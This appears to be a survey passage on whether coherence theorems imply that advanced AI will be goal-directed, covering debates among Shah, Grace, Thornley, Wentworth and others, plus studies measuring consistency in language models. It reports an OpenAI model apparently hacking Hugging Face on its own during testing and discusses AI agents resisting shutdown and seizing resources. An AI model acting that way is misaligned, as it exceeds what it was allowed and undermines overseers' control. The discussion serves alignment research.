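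The conditional claim is easier to defend but less useful. The reviewer conceded that knowing a goal-directed agent is a maximizer "doesn't buy us much" without some limit on its utility function. The reviewer disagreed mainly with Shah's hope of doing without goal-directed AI, arguing that defending the world against dangerous systems would take sophisticated long-term plans, and that an AI able to make such plans is goal-directed almost by definition.

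Shah's counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes for people without seeking power for itself. The reviewer replied that Google Maps uses a model of the world that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own and find that resources help with almost any plan. Knowing that resources are useful is different from pursuing them. But the reviewer pointed out that a person who blindly carries out a plan they can't understand is effectively an extension of the machine. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make planners safe by leaving the execution to humans.

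In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez tried to repair the link between maximizing and having goals by proposing that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as a maximizer. This test gives the intuitive answer for both a chess program and the twitching robot. The chess program counts as goal-directed because it is easier to predict by asking which move would win than by working through its code on paper. The robot doesn't count, since a short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it just as well as one that models the whole universe and assigns utilities to twitches.

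But his definition depends on who is doing the predicting. Shah observed that many of his relatives understand their laptops best as things with goals, which doesn't make the laptops likely to take over the world. Fernandez's version avoids this problem by using the shortest program that predicts the system, regardless of the observer. Another commenter raised a more practical problem. Applying the test to a proposed AI requires predicting how it would behave, and anyone who can do that could check directly whether it would deceive people.

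### What would incoherent behaviour look like?

Yudkowsky predicted that sufficiently optimized agents would appear coherent to humans. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), broadly sides with Shah and asks what an observer would have to see for this prediction to fail. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to an agent's preferences over hypothetical choices at a single moment. Yudkowsky's prediction is about what an agent visibly does over time, so it needs a different definition of coherence.

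Ngo applies two definitions of coherence to Yudkowsky's example of circular taxi rides. If the agent's preferences cover whole histories, it may like going round in a circle, and nothing it does could count as incoherent. If they cover only states, the trip seems to waste $150, but the agent comes home older and with memories of the journey, so strictly speaking it has not returned to the state it left. People ignore such differences, but no theorem requires an agent to do so.

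A revised version of the essay adds more loopholes. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can do anything without being inconsistent. And since observers can't infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, whatever they have seen it do will be consistent with some sufficiently odd set of beliefs. Ngo also came to doubt that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument. He preferred to talk about goal-directedness, which is at least explicitly subjective.

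One commenter suggested rescuing the prediction by grouping histories together when no optimization process in the world is likely to favor one over another. No process favors the robot twitching left-right-right over right-left-left, so those two histories go in the same group, and a utility function defined over groups can't single out either one. Ngo replied that this relies on facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence adds little once those facts are known.

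That seems too dismissive. Another critic gave the example of an *E. coli* bacterium searching for food. Once a biologist has specified what it needs and what resources it has, they can use a coherence theorem to predict how it will swim, and those predictions could be false. Shah agreed that the theorems have content when applied to a particular system, where the necessary assumptions are often obvious. He objects only to the abstract argument, which is meant to reach a conclusion about every intelligent machine without such assumptions.

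### Coherence as a pressure

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts says she thinks Shah's argument misses what matters for a forecast. She points out that even if any behaviour could be coherent, not every behaviour is equally likely. She adds that an agent has to be coherent given what it actually wants, not just under a utility function that an observer invents to fit its behaviour.

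Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something worse than the $5 membership. The assistant may have wanted exactly that sequence of deals. But if it just wants its owner to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these differently from one deal to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

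Grace describes three ways such reasons could shape an AI: the agent may reform itself; its designers or a selection process may favour more coherent versions; or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She develops only the first and expects the others to be similar.

She then argues that an agent under this pressure will usually become more goal-directed. For example, an agent that can't decide between red and blue balls when a red ball trades for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to come to want one exact sequence of trades. With a settled rate it wastes less, so it pushes harder towards what it already wanted.

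An AI that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays has no internal conflict to resolve, and so no internal pressure to change. Its owner may still object. If the owner has refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better.

This is a reasonable account of how coherence could matter without being logically required, but the size of the effect is unknown. Grace notes that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, describes what self-reform requires. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to care, and be able to change its own preferences. It must also draw the right lesson, because an agent that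 has lost money through a series of trades, each of which it liked, might conclude that losing money is good. The page acknowledges that the pressure toward coherence may often be too weak to matter.

Ngo's more basic objection to Grace's argument was that nobody knows what it means for a real machine to have preferences distinct from its behaviour. He compared expected utility to health points in a video game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about why more points are better, but that doesn't mean real people have health points.

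Daniel Kokotajlo replied that if such theorems showed doctors how to decide which patients to treat first, they would be a great advance, even if nobody could define damage. Ngo agreed, but said he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible. By the same reasoning, expected utility could help predict a capable agent's trade-offs and still be a poor guide to how its goals form.

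Grace and Shah ended up close to agreement. Grace said that coherence pushes agents that weakly have goals towards having them strongly. Shah accepted this, but said that the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all, was poorly supported. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system would not care about anything, and thought it "at best questionable" that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did.

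### Training on outcomes

In 2026 a commenter under Shah's post argued that training supplies this missing step. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour that scores well. In almost any environment where the score depends on later outcomes, strategies that run in circles, like the pizza eater's, score lower, so training weeds them out. Shah can still write down a utility function that assigns high utility to circular histories, but an agent with that preference would not survive training.

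As a real-world example, the commenter cited the July 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI model undergoing tests carried out the hack on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026). The commenter argued that a model full of arbitrary preferences about histories would have been too incoherent to manage it.

The reply was that a complete argument must show both that the AI cares about outcomes and that a highly competent agent which cares about outcomes will do dangerous things such as seizing resources. Reinforcement learning, which companies already use to train their models, is a good reason to believe the first claim. But this reason rests on an assumption about how the AI is trained, and no coherence theorem includes that assumption.

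The disagreement is about what counts as doing better. In Yudkowsky's essay, an agent wastes something only by the standard of its own preferences, so an agent that enjoys going in circles wastes nothing. If "better" instead means scoring higher on a measure that depends only on future outcomes, goal-directedness does follow, but largely because it is built into the measure.

The reply is right about the logic. The commenter has the stronger argument about what to expect from systems whose developers reward them for results, and the Hugging Face hack is some evidence of what such training produces. But training removes only the waste that lowers a score, so a tendency to go in circles could persist where it doesn't affect anything the developers measure, or in situations unlike any in training.

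The reply's author also expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem forces them to, so the author sees an opportunity for alignment research. If an AI's goals come from its training, developers may be able to train a capable system that cares about other things as well, such as how it does its work.

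## Are the theorems strong enough? Completeness, independence and tests on language models, 2019 to 2026

Shah and most of his critics accepted that a very capable agent would look like an expected-utility maximizer, and argued about whether that made it dangerous. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the assumption they shared. He reviewed the theorems that writers on AI safety usually cite and found none proving that an agent must either be representable as an expected-utility maximizer or risk following a dominated strategy.

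Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's is about losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain only what an agent believes, not what it wants. Wald's complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes a ranking of outcomes. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from the absence of vulnerabilities. Omohundro overlooked completeness, so he treated any preferences without loops as a full ranking.

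### Preferences with gaps

Completeness requires more of an agent than doing something when faced with two options. If the agent prefers neither, it must be exactly indifferent between them. Thornley points out that an agent can lack a preference without being indifferent, and he tests for the difference by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it gains an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. This person has a gap in their preferences, which violates completeness.

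Call the egg A, the egg with a dollar A+, and the album B. The collector prefers A+ to A but does not rank B against either. The gap can cost them the dollar:

1. The collector has A+. Someone offers B in exchange, and the collector, who has no preference, accepts.
2. Someone then offers A in exchange for B. The collector again has no preference and accepts.

The collector now has the egg but not the dollar. The trades resemble the pizza loop, but the pizza eater preferred every trade to refusing it. The collector could have refused either trade without going against any preference. To avoid such losses, the collector only needs to follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Under this rule, a collector who has turned down A+ refuses A and keeps the album.

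Thornley also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then both Y and Z would be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken X.

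The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most careful attempt to defend all four axioms by showing how breaking them can leave an agent worse off. He offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. But his arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so if Thornley is right, they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

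Gustafsson replied that the collector has no reason to follow the rule. Once the collector holds the album, A+ is gone, and the fact that it used to be available is no reason to reject A. His book defends the principle that a choice should depend only on what is still possible. He also says the rule isn't new, because he had already criticised it there as one version of sticking to a plan.

That may be a good argument about what rationality requires, but Arbital's argument is a prediction about what optimization produces. A training process that scores the whole series of trades will penalise the agent for losing the dollar. The agent could stop losing it by acquiring a complete ranking or by learning to remember what it has refused. The complete ranking is arguably simpler, so training might favour it, but that is a guess rather than a theorem.

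Other critics objected to Thornley's title. One commenter pointed out that the theorems he lists are real and are clearly about some kind of coherence. Thornley answered that he had taken his definition of a coherence theorem from earlier authors. Dutch book theorems do count under Arbital's looser definition, so the title is too strong. But the prediction about advanced AI needs a theorem that covers all of expected utility, and Thornley is right that nobody has cited one.

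### Wentworth's committees

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who defends coherence arguments, had written about these gaps four years earlier in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagines someone who won't swap pepperoni pizza for mushroom or the reverse, but who prefers either to plain cheese and likes pizza with both toppings best. These preferences contain no loop, and nobody can exploit them.

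Wentworth models this person as a committee in which every member has a veto. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Both allow a topping to be added to plain cheese, but one of them will always block a swap between toppings. He shows that such a committee, whose members each have a utility function, can represent any loop-free preferences over a finite set of options. His real-world example is a financial market, which is very hard to exploit but can't in general be described by a single utility function, because what the traders buy as a group depends on how wealth is divided among them. Wentworth left open whether the result extends to choices under uncertainty.

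In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that such a committee would have a reason to change. Suppose it expects one of two equally likely offers. One would raise the pepperoni member's utility by 3 and lower the mushroom member's by 1, and the other would do the reverse. If the members use their vetoes, the one who would lose blocks whichever offer comes, and neither gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The agreement acts as an exchange rate between the two members' preferences, and with enough such agreements the committee would behave like a single maximizer.

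This is a good reason to expect some gaps to close. But the deal works only if the members keep to it. When the offer that makes the mushroom member worse off by 1 arrives, that member would do better to veto it, so the deal relies on the same ability to stick to a plan that Gustafsson objects to in Thornley's rule. The members also have nothing to trade if they expect only offers that favour one side.

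The question matters in practice because Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they remain useful but don't resist being shut down.

Wentworth also contributed a proof. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) considers an agent that moves between states over a fixed number of steps. The result of each action is certain, and the agent cares only about the final state. Suppose the agent can reach every state at every step but always stays where it is. If staying in the kitchen is optimal when it could go to the hall, the agent must value the kitchen at least as much as the hall. If staying in the hall is also optimal when it could go to the kitchen, it must value the two equally. The same reasoning applies to every pair of states, so always staying put is optimal only if the agent values all states equally.

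The theorem generalises this. If conflicts between an agent's choices link all the final states, directly or through a chain, then the choices fit only equal values for those states. Otherwise, some unequal values also fit. Shah's construction can make any behaviour optimal by rewarding each action as it happens. The post partly answers this by ruling out such rewards, and argues that coherence is a meaningful requirement when an agent is trying to influence something far from its present choice.

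But the theorem treats gaps in preference as ties. Suppose the collector gets a single offer and would refuse to trade the album for the egg, or the egg for the album, whether or not the egg comes with a dollar. The theorem would then value the album the same as the egg and the same as the egg plus the dollar, so those two must also be worth the same. It therefore counts the collector as incoherent, even though the collector loses nothing. It shows only that no useful set of values over final states fits the collector's choices. The theorem also leaves out uncertainty, and the post acknowledges that the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

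### The two-penny switch again

Independence has a similar problem. The player in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* loses two pennies because they prefer gamble B before the coin toss and gamble A after tails, and never look ahead. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling such a choice:

| Player | Before the toss | After tails | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Pays a penny to move the switch to B | Pays a penny to move it back | Gamble A, two pennies poorer |
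| Foresighted | Expects to move it back, so leaves it at A | Leaves it at A | Gamble A, no money lost |
| Plan-keeping | Pays a penny to move it to B | Refuses to pay again | Gamble B, one penny poorer |

The foresighted player avoids this pump but not every pump. Suppose the switch starts at B, and someone offers to lock it there for $5. Before the toss the player prefers B, but they know they will move the switch to A after tails unless it is locked, so they pay. They could have had B for free by leaving the switch alone.

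The plan-keeping player also avoids this loss, but has to turn down a gamble they prefer at that moment. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that this is rational. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for two thousand years before discovering consistent geometries without it. The post relies on Peter Hammond's 1988 result that independence follows if an agent carries out its plans and also chooses, at each point, only on the basis of what is still possible. An agent that carries out its plans but still cares about what might have happened can therefore violate independence without being money-pumped.

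In the best reply, Thornley pointed out that foresighted players can be money-pumped. The post had denied this, and its author conceded the point. Thornley also repeated a dilemma from Gustafsson's book. When the time comes to refuse the second penny, the plan-keeping player either acts against their own preference or has changed it. Acting against it seems irrational, and changing it does nothing to defend the original preference. The post's author answered that the player's preference was always about the whole plan, so it never changed.

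Thornley can make this objection even though his rule for the collector also depends on the past. The collector has no preference between the album and the egg, and so gives up nothing by following the rule. The plan-keeping player does prefer A after tails, and has to override that preference to keep to the plan. Completeness is therefore the weaker point in the Arbital argument, because an agent can violate it safely without ever acting against what it wants.

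Thornley also doubts that the Allais choices violate independence. Someone who misses a near-certain fortune may feel much worse than someone who loses a long shot, and winning nothing while bitterly disappointed is a different outcome from simply winning nothing. The author objected that this makes the axiom unfalsifiable, since a suitable feeling could excuse any choice. That objection is fair, and similar to the one about utility functions over whole histories. One commenter suggested a test in which the money goes to a charity and the chooser never learns the result, which would remove the disappointment. Another said they would still make the Allais choices.

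The post's positive case for dropping independence is weaker. One argument is that a gambler with a large safety net can take more risk, so the rest of the package should matter. But in a mixture of two gambles, the safety net pays out only when the risky gamble isn't played, so it doesn't protect the gambler from losing that gamble. The Allais choices also show the opposite pattern. In the original version, people play safe when the shared part is $1 million and take the risk when it is nothing.

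Another argument comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme whose proponents judge a bet by how fast it makes one person's wealth grow over time. Suppose a coin flip adds 50% to a gambler's wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% a round, but one win and one loss leave the gambler with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they had. Refusing to play repeatedly is sensible. But as a commenter noted, an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would refuse too, and such an agent satisfies independence. The author replied that the two approaches diverge when winnings add up instead of multiplying, because under ergodicity economics the gambler should then ignore risk. But ignoring risk can lead to ruin when the bets are large.

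The post also defends people who avoid unknown odds. In the Ellsberg paradox, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix, and most people would rather bet on red than on black. The post argues that uncertainty about the mix lowers a gambler's average growth rate. Its formula for that rate is p × log(1 + f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f), where p is the chance of winning and f is the fraction of wealth staked. The argument fails because, for a fixed stake, the formula is linear in p, so averaging the growth rate over the possible urns gives the same result as using the average p. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that, under general conditions and with minimal assumptions about the agent, people with such preferences will give up something they could have kept for free and gain nothing in return.

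### Consistency in language models

Researchers have also begun to measure how consistent real AI systems are, though they don't all define consistency the same way. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models of many sizes, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome. Larger models gave more decisive answers and had fewer loops in their preferences. In the largest, the chance that three outcomes formed a loop was below 1%. As models grew, the value they placed on a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

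This is coherence in roughly von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and the trend favours Yudkowsky's prediction. But the models had to pick one option from each pair, so an even split between two answers could reflect indifference, a gap in the model's preferences, or a habit of choosing whichever option comes first. Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one option would help distinguish these explanations.

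In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times and split the errors into bias, which repeats across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Their "incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 0, a model that always answers 3 has an incoherence of 0, and a model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has an incoherence of 1.

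The paper tested reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires. As the models reasoned or acted for longer, a larger share of their error came from variance. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but not on the hardest ones. The paper concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

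A critique on LessWrong in February 2026 objected that the paper overstated its results, since larger models were more coherent in many of its experiments, and that it shifted from its technical definition of incoherence to the everyday one. The second objection matters more for the Arbital argument, because a model with consistent preferences could still make erratic mistakes on a hard physics question, and a model that gave the same wrong answer every time could still have circular preferences. Neither study offered models a series of trades to see whether they would pay to end up where they started, which would be the most direct test of Yudkowsky's prediction.
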